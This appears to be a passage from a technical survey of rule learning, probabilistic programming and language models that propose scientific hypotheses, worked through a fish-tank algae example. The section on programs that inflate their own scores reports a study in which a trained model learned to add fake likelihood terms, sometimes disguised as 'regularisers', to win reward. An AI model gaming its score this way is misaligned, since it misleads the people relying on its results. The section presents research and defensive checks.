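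*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the generator in Popper's ILP loop with a language model and keeps Prolog as the tester. On a set of 30 tasks, Popper and all three versions of the hybrid solved every task.

| Generator | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Popper's constraint solver | 6.8 | 82 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 seconds |
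| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds |

The language models needed fewer guesses but took longer to make each one. To test whether they relied on the meanings of words like "parent", Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a code such as p1. The models still solved all 30 tasks but needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rounds, so the meaningful names had helped them search.

These tasks came from Popper's own collection and contained no noise, so they couldn't show whether the hybrid succeeds where Popper fails. The hybrid also gives up Popper's guarantee, because a language model may fail to find a rule that exists. When Benterki and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 Pro to shorten a correct theory for a task with no negative examples, it produced a theory that passed every test but was wrong.

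### Rules that fit but do not generalise

Passing the tests is only limited evidence for a theory, even when a computer has checked every example. The theory "a tank blooms if it is tank 1, tank 2 or tank 3" is correct for all eight tanks but useless for predicting whether a ninth will bloom. ILP programs usually avoid such theories by restricting the language or preferring short rules, but language models often write longer versions of them.

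*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measures how often solvers can find a logical rule that fits a set of examples. Each problem shows several small worlds with up to 12 objects, described by two properties and two relations. Some objects are marked, and the solver has to write one first-order formula that picks out the marked objects in every world. In the version where solvers can see all the facts, the best language model solved 51% of the problems and a specialised symbolic solver solved 66%.

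Batzoglou then tested the formulas on new worlds generated by the same hidden rule. Some models had found both a compact formula and a bloated one for the same problem, and both fit all the original worlds. The compact formulas were right in 87% of the new worlds and the bloated ones in 12.5%.

This problem remains even with a better search. In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), Batzoglou had a language model propose a formula, used a symbolic program to repair the formula's errors, and showed the best version to the model for another attempt. On 64 difficult problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found a formula that fitted all the given worlds 58% of the time on its first attempt. Repeating the original prompt raised this to 78%, and the repair loop to 89%.

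But only 33% of the problems ended with a formula that was also right in every new world. The formulas that fitted averaged 197 parts, even after a program simplified them. They are written in exact logic with every symbol defined, but few people could say what one of them means. Every formula no longer than the hidden rule was right in all the new worlds, compared with at most 1.7% of those more than 25 parts longer than the rule.

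## Attaching probabilities to logical rules and programs

If theory A allowed no exceptions, tank 8 alone would reduce its likelihood to zero, no matter how many other tanks it predicted correctly. A program containing both the theory and the notebook's records could also prove both that tank 8 bloomed and that it didn't, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, asked four members of a university department to describe it in logic. The volunteers wrote 96 formulas, such as "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her adviser". Such formulas are usually but not always true, and the combined collection was inconsistent. Richardson and Domingos point out that the few interesting formulas without exceptions cover only a fraction of what people know.

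So far, we have handled exceptions by adding a 10% allowance for error by hand. Several languages have uncertainty built in: they assign probabilities to facts, assign weights to rules, or let programs make random choices.

### Facts with probabilities

Prolog treats every fact as certain. In ProbLog, an extension of Prolog that De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2007, a fact can have a probability instead, while the rules stay certain. Suppose the owner hasn't checked tank 9 today. She could write:

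```
0.8 :: warm(tank9).
0.5 :: lamp_on(tank9).
0.4 :: sunny(tank9).
lit(T) :- lamp_on(T).
lit(T) :- sunny(T).
bloom(T) :- warm(T), lit(T).
```

ProbLog assumes that the three facts are independent. Each can be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds, and the rules determine whether the tank blooms in each one. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) defines the probability of a query as the total probability of the worlds in which it holds. Tank 9 blooms in three of them:

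| Warm | Lamp on | Sunny | Probability of this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The probability of a bloom is therefore 0.56. There are two ways to prove that the tank blooms, one through the lamp (0.40) and one through the sun (0.32). Adding these probabilities would give 0.72, which is too high because it counts twice the world in which both proofs hold. MYCIN's method of combining evidence would give 0.59, which is also too high because both proofs depend on the water being warm.

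The same table can be used to reason from the algae back to the lamp. If the owner finds algae in tank 9, only these three worlds are still possible, and their probabilities add up to 0.56. The lamp is on in two of them, whose probabilities add up to 0.40, so the probability that the lamp is on rises from 50% to 0.40/0.56, or about 71%.

ProbLog can also find the most probable proof of an answer, which *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) calls its explanation. In this example, the explanation is "tank 9 is warm and its lamp is on". Anyone can check this quickly, but it accounts for only 0.40 of the answer's 0.56 probability, and someone who read only this proof wouldn't learn that sunlight mattered.

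To make theory A fail 10% of the time, the owner can add the fact `0.9 :: normal(T)` for each tank and make "normal" a third condition of the rule. Another fact, with probability 0.1, can make the remaining tanks bloom occasionally. The probability of `normal(T)` stays 0.9 whatever other rules she adds, so a reader can understand the number without studying the rest of the program.

### Rules with weights

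Markov logic attaches the uncertainty to the rules. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable, but not impossible. Richardson and Domingos define the probability of a world as

P(world) = (1 ÷ Z) × exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of rule 1, and n₁ is the number of cases in which rule 1 holds in that world. If the rule holds for seven of eight tanks, n₁ is 7. Z is the sum of the exponential terms for all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

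Take a single tank and the rule "if the tank is lit, it blooms", with a weight of 2.2. An if-then rule fails only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so just one of the four possible worlds breaks it:

| World | Exponential term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| lit, bloom | exp(2.2) ≈ 9 | 9/28 |
| lit, no bloom | exp(0) = 1 | 1/28 |
| unlit, bloom | exp(2.2) ≈ 9 | 9/28 |
| unlit, no bloom | exp(2.2) ≈ 9 | 9/28 |

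If the tank is lit, it blooms with probability 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, so a weight of 2.2 looks like another way of writing 90%.

If we now add the rule "if the tank is warm, it blooms", also with a weight of 2.2, a warm, lit tank without algae breaks both rules. That makes it 81 times less probable than one with algae, so the chance of a bloom is 99%. If we know only that the tank is lit, the chance is now 94%, so the first rule's unchanged weight of 2.2 no longer corresponds to 90%.

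The rule's weight also affects the probability of its condition. The tank has a 50% probability of being lit without any rules, but adding only the first rule lowers this to 10/28, or 36%, because only a lit tank can break the rule. Richardson and Domingos found it useful to give each basic property its own weight, which roughly accounts for how common the property is, so the other weights can represent how properties depend on one another.

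When rules share variables, as they usually do, no single weight determines a rule's probability, so a reader who wants to know what a weight of 2.2 means has to calculate with all the rules together. People who write rules by hand don't have to guess the weights. They can state how often each rule should hold and have a computer find weights that fit. Publishing those frequencies next to the rules would also help readers, although they would still need the weights to check a prediction.

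Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) point out in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* that weights learned from a domain with one number of objects often produce extreme probabilities in a domain with a different number. Suppose the owner uses one net for all her tanks and has the rule "if two tanks share a net and one has algae, so does the other", with a weight of 0.5. If three tanks have algae, a fourth has an 82% chance of having it too. In a shop where 20 tanks with algae share a net with one more, the same weight gives that tank a chance of more than 99.99%.

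Despite these difficulties, Markov logic allows contradictory rules and influences that run in both directions, such as algae spreading between two tanks. In a Bayesian network, a common way to represent causes, each number is an ordinary conditional probability, but no chain of influences may lead back to its starting point. Bengio and colleagues want theories to state the direct causes of each thing, so their design is closer to a Bayesian network, and its numbers should be easier to read.

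### Running a program backwards

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, and so defines a probability distribution over possible data. We can write all three tank theories as one program:

```
theory = choose A, B or C in the ratio 4 : 1 : 16
for each tank:
    if the theory's conditions hold:
        bloom with probability 0.9
    otherwise:
        bloom with probability 0.1
```

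The ratio comes from the priors we calculated earlier, which were 1/16, 1/64 and 1/4. The program runs forwards when it picks a theory and generates a notebook from it. The owner already has a notebook and wants to know which theory produced it, so she needs to run the program backwards, from data to causes.

The simplest way to do this is rejection sampling. She runs the program many times and discards every run that doesn't match her notebook. She also has it simulate a ninth tank, which is warm and lit and has snails. On average, a million runs would give:

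| Theory | Runs that choose it | Runs that match the notebook | Matching runs in which the new tank blooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190,476 | 9,110 | 8,199 |
| B | 47,619 | 2,278 | 228 |
| C | 761,905 | 450 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,838 | 8,832 |

Theory A accounts for 77% of the matching runs, B for 19% and C for 4%, the same posteriors we found with Bayes' rule. The new tank blooms in 8,832 of the 11,838 matching runs, or 75%, which is also the average we calculated earlier from the three posteriors. The owner didn't have to calculate that average herself, because counting the matching runs already weights each theory by how many of its runs reproduced her notebook.

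Rejection sampling becomes impractical as the data grow. With 80 tanks in the same proportions, only about one run in 67 trillion would match. Probabilistic programming languages therefore have an "observe" instruction. For each tank in the notebook, the program multiplies the run's score by the probability of the result the owner recorded, instead of generating a result at random. That probability is 0.9 if the theory predicts the recorded result and 0.1 if it doesn't. One run for each theory then gives the exact answer.

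### What exact inference costs

Exact answers are possible here because there are only three theories. A ProbLog program with 30 uncertain facts has about a billion worlds, and *Nesting Probabilistic Inference* (2011) notes that complex problems can take a lot of time and memory.

Exact inference in Markov logic is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting every solution to a logical puzzle. Counting them all is at least as hard as finding one, which can already be hard. Richardson and Domingos's university database allowed for 4,106,841 basic statements, each true or false, so the number of possible worlds has more than a million digits. They estimated probabilities by sampling instead, repeatedly redrawing the truth value of one statement at a time given the values of related statements. According to *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025), no known algorithm,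 including sampling, can estimate the probabilities to any desired accuracy in a reasonable (polynomial) time for every Markov logic network.

If the theories are programs, there are infinitely many of them, so *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) replaces the exact posterior with a weighted set of programs written by a language model. It also groups programs that behave identically on all the inputs of interest, so "warm and lit" and "lit and warm" would share one probability. But if the language model never writes the correct program, changing the weights on the others cannot recover it.

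### Searching for programs before language models

Early systems searched small languages that experts had designed for one kind of data. The best known is the Automatic Statistician, which Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) describe in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*. It models how a quantity changes over time by combining five basic patterns: constants, straight lines, smooth curves, repeating cycles and random noise. It can add or multiply these patterns, or switch between them at a particular date.

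It builds up a model step by step, always keeping the best extension it has found. To compare models, it uses the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log(probability of the data under the model) + (number of parameters) × log(number of data points)

Lower scores are better, so an extra pattern has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters.

The system then translates the model into English. Each basic pattern has a stock phrase that works as a noun or a modifier. Given 400 years of measurements of the sun's brightness, the system reported an approximately periodic function with a period of 10.8 years, which applied until 1643 and again from 1716. This is the solar cycle, and the gap is the Maunder minimum, when sunspots almost disappeared. Lloyd and colleagues removed one pattern from the modelling language because its mix of long-term and short-term changes was hard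 to describe. Even so, they reported state-of-the-art accuracy in extrapolating 13 time series.

The English is readable, and it is faithful to the model because it is derived directly from the model. But it describes only the shape of the data. Someone who reads that the sun has a cycle of 10.8 years doesn't learn what causes the cycle.

The Automatic Statistician chooses a single model. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that collects many programs, roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The system makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that raise its posterior probability. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers it, so the search doesn't get stuck. Saad and colleagues proved that this kind of search converges on the correct posterior if it runs for long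 enough.

Of 60 programs collected for records of airline passengers from 1948 to 1960, 97% contained a repeating cycle or an abrupt change. This percentage estimates the probability that the data have such a feature. The fish-tank owner could use the same method to estimate the probability that snails matter. Only theory B mentions snails, so the estimate would be 19%. With this method, she can learn from a large collection of theories without studying each one.

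### Language models that write the programs

Both of those systems depended on experts to design the language. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) instead has GPT-4 write programs for PyMC, a general-purpose Python library. PyMC fits each program to the data, and a language model criticises the results in a separate call. GPT-4 then uses the criticism and the best programs so far to write the next batch.

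The programs matched ones written by human experts on 9 of 12 datasets. The 12 consisted of four real datasets and two simulated versions of each, one with its descriptions and column names removed. The language model, GPT-4, relied on those names. On simulated counts of peregrine falcons, it chose a standard equation for population growth when it knew what the data were. That equation couldn't represent the initial decline, and it scored −179 against the expert's −130 (higher is better). Without the names, GPT-4 chose an ordinary polynomial, which predicted better, scoring −136, but whose coefficients have no biological meaning. On simulated hospital data, removing the names lowered the score from −38 to −64.

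A single program becomes hard to write once it has to describe a complicated world. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs about a video game instead. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another how fast the player moves on a platform. The model wrote ordinary code with definite predictions, because it was better at this than at writing probabilistic programs. PoE-World then spread some probability over other outcomes and combined the programs:

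P(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Here p₁ is the probability that program 1 gives to the next state, and θ₁ is a weight that the system learns from the data. The system deletes programs with very low weights.

The system started from less than a minute of play and could then practise for up to 3,000 steps. A planning program used its predictions to choose moves. The table compares it with WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole game, and with PPO, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must collect a key to score any points.

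| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less experience than PPO, though PPO was much better at Pong with enough practice. The score of 100 on Montezuma's Revenge is also less reliable than it looks, since the planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts. The system learned from a list of named objects rather than from the screen itself. Separate software produced that list, and the researchers had to adjust the software by hand for each game.

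Another approach is to write a new program for every question. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tests this with stories about sports tournaments. A language model translates the story's observations and questions into code, lists background knowledge that might matter, works out what depends on what, and writes a program that includes only those things. Rejection sampling then gives the answers. If the story mentions that an athlete has taken an energy drink, the program can include a variable for energy drinks. This resembles Fornasiere and colleagues' idea of writing out only the part of a world model that a question needs.

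In three experiments with 78, 80 and 20 people, the programs' answers were generally closer to human judgements than those of the same language model working alone. The difference was largest when other participants had added unexpected details to the stories. Wong and colleagues measured agreement with people, not whether the answers were correct.

Newer systems revise their programs as data arrive. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), each hypothesis is a sentence paired with a Python program that implements it. The system holds several hypotheses at once, reweights them after each example and has a language model revise some of them. It was tested on 250 tasks in which people had to work out how one list of numbers becomes another. With 5 proposals per example, it predicted human accuracy better than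 an older system did with 500,000.

But holding only a few hypotheses makes the order of the evidence matter. If the examples of a number category begin with 30, 31 and 33, both people and the system tend to settle on "numbers around 30", even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same answer either way, since the product of the likelihoods doesn't depend on their order. This order effect makes the system a good model of human learning, but a scientist AI's conclusions shouldn't depend on the order in which it sees the evidence.

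### Programs that inflate their own scores

Besides "observe", many probabilistic languages have an instruction that adds any number the programmer chooses to a program's score. Statisticians can use it legitimately, for example to include expert knowledge. But if someone adds a line to theory C that multiplies its likelihood by 1,000, its posterior rises from 4% to 98%, although it predicts the tanks no better than before.

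Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found that language models learn this trick. They trained a small model to write PyMC programs and rewarded it according to the log-likelihood that each program reported for three coin flips. Without the trick, a program cannot score above 0, because that would mean giving the data a probability greater than 1. In both training runs, the researchers found programs with inflated scores by the fifth step, and some later reached the maximum permitted reward of 20. Some of the added terms had names like "regulariser", which is a normal part of statistical practice, so a reader who trusted the names would have missed the problem.

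Adding up a theory's probabilities for all possible results exposes this cheating, because a genuine theory's probabilities must total 1. Three coin flips have only eight possible results, so Karwowski and colleagues could check them all. Eight tanks have 256 possible results, and the doctored version of theory C would give them probabilities that add up to 1,000.

Larger problems have too many results to list, so Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language. Its programs must observe each piece of data exactly once, cannot add arbitrary numbers to their scores and cannot use improper probability distributions. They proved that no program in this language can inflate its score. They also built a checker based on these rules for Stan, a popular statistical language, and estimated that 62% of 1,163 existing Stan models would pass it with minor changes or none.

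They present score inflation as a particular risk for the scientist AI because it would search for theories under the same kind of pressure. The restrictions ensure a fair comparison between theories, but a program can satisfy them and still be wrong or unreadable. The restrictions also apply only when the program calculates its own likelihood, so a design that uses a neural network to estimate likelihoods would need different checks.

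### Where the programs stop being readable

Length is the most obvious problem. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. The short program is easier to read but much less accurate. It lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets, neither of which is possible in the game. A person can understand any single rule about skulls or platforms in the long program, but would have to read more than 4,000 lines to understand the whole model, which covers only one room of a 1984 video game.

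PoE-World's weights interact as they do in Markov logic, so understanding each rule separately isn't enough to know what the system will predict. If two programs each give a bloom a probability of 90%, and both have a weight of 1, the combined probability is 99%. An auditor has to find every program that affects the prediction and calculate their joint result.

Explanations in English can also differ from the code. Wong and colleagues found cases where the language model described a team's performance as depending on its members' average speed, but the program didn't calculate an average. The model's code also often failed to carry an injury forward to later matches until the researchers supplied code for handling time. They used Llama 3.1, which is now old, and current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But someone who reads only the description can't tell whether the program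 matches it.

A familiar name may hide the part of a program that is hardest to understand. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to improve a model of predators and prey while keeping it interpretable to an ecologist. One of its programs included a quantity named `handling_time_modifier`. Ecologists know handling time as the time a predator spends on each animal it catches, so the name makes sense to them. But the program calculates the quantity with a neural network, and the code doesn't show how it depends on the number of prey.

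DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds this combination into the language. Its programs can contain neural predicates, facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. If the `looks_green` network from earlier gives a photograph of tank 9 a probability of 0.8, the program treats this like any other ProbLog fact with that probability. The networks can be trained through the logic using only the correct final answers, so nobody has to label the intermediate facts. In one demonstration, the system learned to recognise handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sums.

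Learning this way can attach a network to the wrong name. Suppose the owner trains two networks, named "warm" and "lit", on photographs that show each tank's thermometer and lamp, and tells the system only which tanks bloomed. Theory A requires both conditions, and their order makes no difference. The "warm" network could therefore learn to detect the lamp, and the "lit" network to read the thermometer, without changing any forecast. When a tank with a broken lamp stays clear, the system would give cold water as the reason, and she might buy a heater instead of fixing the lamp.

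## Having language models propose and refine hypotheses in words

The fish-tank owner decided which properties to record before any program began searching, so the programs could only find theories about warmth, light and snails. A language model doesn't need a list of properties. Suppose the owner's diary mentions that her nephew feeds tank 3 twice a day. A model given the diary could propose that overfeeding causes blooms, which would explain why tank 3 bloomed and tank 8 didn't, even though the two tanks match on every property in her notebook.

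Hypotheses written as ordinary sentences can mention anything, but their predictions have to be calculated separately. A language model also doesn't work through the alternatives in a fixed order, so nobody can be sure it has considered the right one.

### Propose, score and revise

Most systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Show a language model some of the data.
2. Have it write several candidate hypotheses.
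3. Score each candidate by how well it predicts the data.
4. Show the model the best candidate and the cases it got wrong, ask for a revision, and score again.
5. Test the final hypothesis on held-out cases, which played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose the owner shows a model tanks 1 to 5 and holds back the others. The model's best first hypothesis is "lit tanks bloom", which is right for all but tank 5. Tank 5 is cool, so the model changes the hypothesis to "warm, lit tanks bloom", which fits all five. On the held-out tanks, the revised hypothesis is right about 6 and 7 and wrong about 8.

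A model can read data on five tanks in a prompt, but a table with a million rows is too long. The model can write code to query the table, or someone can calculate summaries for the model to read. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents summaries of how an outcome varied with the conditions, and the predictions implied by the agents' hypotheses became 10 percentage points more accurate. The summaries added no new observations, so the agents had not been using all the evidence they already had.

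A model that writes only one hypothesis usually produces the most obvious one. Sampling several, with some randomness in the choice of words, makes it more likely that one fits the data, but every extra candidate has to be scored.

The most reliable way to score a sentence is to translate it into code and run it. The program gives the same answer every time, and running it on another thousand cases takes almost no compute. But the translation may misinterpret a vague word, and some sentences are hard to translate at all. No short program can decide whether a hotel review "sounds insincere". For such hypotheses, a language model can read each review and apply the sentence directly. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) counts a hypothesis as valid only if it can be used this way to assign any example to one of two groups.

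A model can rank hypotheses by how plausible they seem even before there are data. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), researchers give a model a survey of a field and a research question, then measure the probability it assigns to the wording of each of 16 candidate answers. These probabilities ranked the candidates better than asking a model to judge them. But such a score depends on what the model has already read, so it could penalise a correct hypothesis for being surprising.

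Revision helps because the errors often show which condition is missing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the loop to sentences describing what a feature inside a language model responds to. For one feature, revision produced descriptions that specified colloquial French. When revision didn't improve a description, it was usually because the feature was poorly defined or responded to several unrelated things, so no single sentence could describe it well.

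### The first experiments

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues gave a language model samples from two collections of text and asked it to complete a sentence describing how they differed. A second model then checked each description against more samples, and the system ranked the descriptions by how well they separated the collections. A 2023 follow-up also gave the model the user's goal. Someone comparing patients' reports about two drugs, for example, might want to know about side effects and have no use for a difference in the reports' length.

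*Hypothesis Search* (2023) added a step that translates hypotheses into code. A language model wrote hypotheses in English about puzzles in which one coloured grid turns into another, then wrote programs to implement each hypothesis. Both stages improved the results. The approach took a lot of computation, since ten hypotheses with eight programs each already mean 80 programs for one puzzle. The researchers therefore also looked for ways to discard hypotheses before translating them.

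Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested the full loop with GPT-4 on four kinds of problem: working out which objects set off a machine, translating commands in an invented language, finding how one list of numbers becomes another, and doing the same for small grids. The table gives the percentage of problems on which every held-out case was right.

| Method | Machine | Invented language | Lists | Grids |
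|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly, without stating a rule | 28 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| One rule, no revision | 45 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| Best of five rules, no revision | 48 | 70 | 52 | 9 |
| Best of five rules, up to three rounds | 59 | 85 | 61 | 15 |

Proposing more rules and revising them both helped. Explicit rules also worked better on unfamiliar cases. When Qiu and colleagues tested longer lists than GPT-4 had seen, the accuracy of its direct answers dropped sharply, while the accuracy of the rules dropped less.

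These results depended on ordinary software to apply the rules. When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules for the invented language, its success rate fell from more than 80% to almost zero. It could write a correct rule and then fail to follow it when making predictions. Current models follow instructions far better.

### How much newer systems find

On real data, nobody knows the full list of true hypotheses, so researchers create datasets from rules they have chosen and count how many of those rules a system recovers. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such datasets, including one of descriptions of university applicants. A model had to identify from the text that grades in mathematics mattered, and then work out how they affected admission. The recovery score multiplies the share of relevant features a system finds by how accurately it describes their effects.

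The best model recovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses when there was one relevant feature and no noise. The best score fell to 38.8% when the outcome depended on more complicated combinations of features. The four models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, are now well out of date.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests newer systems on a harder problem. Each of its 15 datasets has at least a million rows and more than 50 variables, and the agent receives only the table and the outcome to explain. The data come from causal models containing 351 planted hypotheses in total. Hypotheses must take a form such as "customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave." The evaluator tests each proposed hypothesis by changing the relevant variables in the hidden causal model, so a mere correlation doesn't count.

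All four systems below used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| System | Proposals that were correct | Planted hypotheses found | Minutes per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% | 12 |
| Language model given the variables that predict best | 20% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 31% | 39% | 55 |
| HypAgent, designed for this task | 47% | 51% | 45 |

After HypAgent accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts the variation that the hypothesis explains and searches what is left, so that it doesn't keep rediscovering the strongest effects. Without this step, it proposed 69% more duplicate hypotheses.

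HypAgent missed 172 planted hypotheses, but in only 53 of those cases did it fail to find the relevant variable. In 87 it found a variable but described the wrong kind of relationship, and in 32 it got the size of the effect wrong. The test is strict about size, so a claim of seven points fails if the true effect is six. But a language model invented the planted hypotheses, which may make them easier for other language models to guess.

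Finding a pattern doesn't explain how it arises. Xie and colleagues therefore took mechanisms from published papers, used them to generate outcomes for real scientific datasets, and asked agents to explain the results. A separate language model then read only the agent's hypothesis and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. This kept the agent from relying on anything it had noticed in the data but left out of its hypothesis.

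| What the separate model read | Correct on easy tasks | Correct on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations and numbers | 97% | 98% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 88% | 83% |
| Hypothesis by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 49% |
| Hypothesis by Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 29% |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38% | 40% |
| Nothing | 17% | 17% |

An agent that produced no valid answer within the 30 minutes allowed per task received the score for an empty hypothesis. Every general agent failed this way on at least 11 of the 300 tasks, and the worst failed on 86, so the scores partly measure whether an agent finished. The best agent was still far from the true mechanism.

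### Sentences that fit anything

A description in words can also be correct but too vague to use. In the table above, leaving out the equations and numbers lowered the true mechanism's score by 9 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones.

"Algae bloom when conditions favour growth" is much vaguer, and no result from a tank could refute it. Scoring with probabilities should penalise such a sentence. If it gives every tank a 50% chance of blooming, its likelihood for the eight tanks is 1/256, or 0.0039, a twelfth of theory A's.

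But the sentence may avoid this penalty if a language model does the scoring. The model has learned that algae grow well in warmth and light, so it could interpret "conditions favour growth" as "warm and lit" and predict as well as theory A. The sentence would then get a high score for information it doesn't contain. The same can happen in systems such as WorldLLM, which use a language model to estimate how well a theory explains the data.

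Giving the sentence to a reader who knows nothing else about the problem can expose this. Xie and colleagues replaced subject-specific terms with neutral ones so that their separate model couldn't easily fill gaps from memory. Given an empty hypothesis, that model scored 17%, so it could predict little on its own. The owner could do the same by renaming "warm" and "lit" as "property 1" and "property 2". A reader could still make predictions from Theory A, but not from the vague sentence.

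Another remedy is to require a form that leaves less room for interpretation. DiscoveryBench, a benchmark described in *Agentics 2.0* (2026), divides a hypothesis into context, variables and the relationship between them, and scores each part. The best result in a 2025 comparison was 33.7 out of 100. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) asks for claims about neural-network designs in a fixed form: a certain change helps more when another part of the network is of a given type than when it isn't. Measured accuracies can show whether such a claim is true.

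### Familiar ideas

Language models are trained on a lot of text about algae, so a model might propose theory A before it is given any observations of the tanks. Theory A could be right, but proposing it would not be evidence that the model had learned anything from the notebook.

Liu and colleagues checked for this by asking models for hypotheses without showing them any data. On the simplest versions of two tasks, university admissions and shoe sales, the models still recovered more than half of the true hypotheses. On the other two, which involved voting and personality, they recovered less than 20%. A high score on the first two tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system can learn from data.

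The researchers then reversed the admissions rules, so that a student got in with an F in mathematics instead of an A. Most models still found the simplest reversed rules, but the average recovery rate fell below 15% as the rules became more complex. A scientist AI would face this problem whenever the truth contradicts what people have written, which is when a new theory would be most valuable.

Asking for original ideas can also make hypotheses less plausible. On real datasets, hypotheses based only on published papers had the highest average ratings for plausibility and the lowest for novelty. Repeated revision produced the hypotheses rated most novel, but they were rated less plausible. GPT-4o gave these ratings, and its standard of plausibility probably also came from familiar texts.

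HypotheSAEs, a method from 2025, reduces the influence of familiar ideas by using the language model only in the last step. A neural network first learns a large set of features from a collection of texts, and a statistical method selects the ones that predict the outcome. The language model then describes each selected feature in words, based on examples. The data therefore determine which patterns are described, although the descriptions can still be wrong.

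### Valid alternatives that the model never mentions

Language models can also miss alternatives that fit the data perfectly. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used problems for which a computer can list every valid hypothesis. In one, a model sees a stack of blocks from above and has to propose arrangements that would produce that view. The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were valid answers and showed the model its earlier proposals.

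When 125 arrangements were possible, GPT-5 proposed only valid ones, but it repeated itself so often that it found only 75% of them. On a problem with 160 possible causal graphs, it found 71%, and Grok-4 found 58%. Drawing valid answers at random, with repeats allowed, would find about 63% on average, while a program that kept a list of its earlier answers would have found them all.

The models tended to miss the more complex hypotheses. On a problem about combining genes with "and", "or" and "not", GPT-5 found 61% of the valid formulas with up to three operators and none of the longer ones. When Chen and colleagues told the models how complex each proposal should be, Grok-4's share of the complex formulas rose from 0% to 17%, but GPT-5 found only 3% of them and its share of the simple ones fell by 14 percentage points.

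Drawing more samples did not reliably help, because a model can keep producing the same few hypotheses. Suppose 100 hypotheses fit the data, but a model gives 99% of its probability to five of them. In 100 samples, we expect at most one from outside those five, so we would get no more than about six different hypotheses. Even 1,000 samples would give no more than about 15.

The prompts in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) ask for three hypotheses at a time and require at least two to differ in their main structure, so the model can't just change a number. Every fifth round, the model may also bring back up to two discarded hypotheses, which the system refits to all the current data, since a hypothesis that looked poor after five tanks may look good after fifty. *Before the Action* (2026) judges each hypothesis individually and also scores the set for its breadth and for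 how distinct its members are.

### Keeping a population of hypotheses

A varied list of hypotheses is useful to a scientist AI only if each one comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be true. In 2023, Ellis had a language model propose hypotheses as sentences, then translated them into code and weighted them with Bayes' rule. The 2026 system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues also uses its hypotheses to choose the next experiment.

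It looks for the experiment with the greatest expected information gain, which is how much the result would reduce our uncertainty about the theories on average. The owner could set up any of three new tanks:

| New tank | Theories that predict a bloom | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| warm, lit, with snails | A and C | 0.35 bits |
| cool, lit, without snails | C | 0.09 bits |
| warm, lit, without snails | A, B and C | 0 bits |

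The first tank is the best choice because it separates A from B, the two most probable theories. The last wouldn't help her choose between the theories, since all three predict the same chance of it blooming. There are usually too many possible experiments to score, so a language model suggests some and the system calculates the gain for each. If only one hypothesis remains, every experiment has a gain of zero, even if that hypothesis is wrong.

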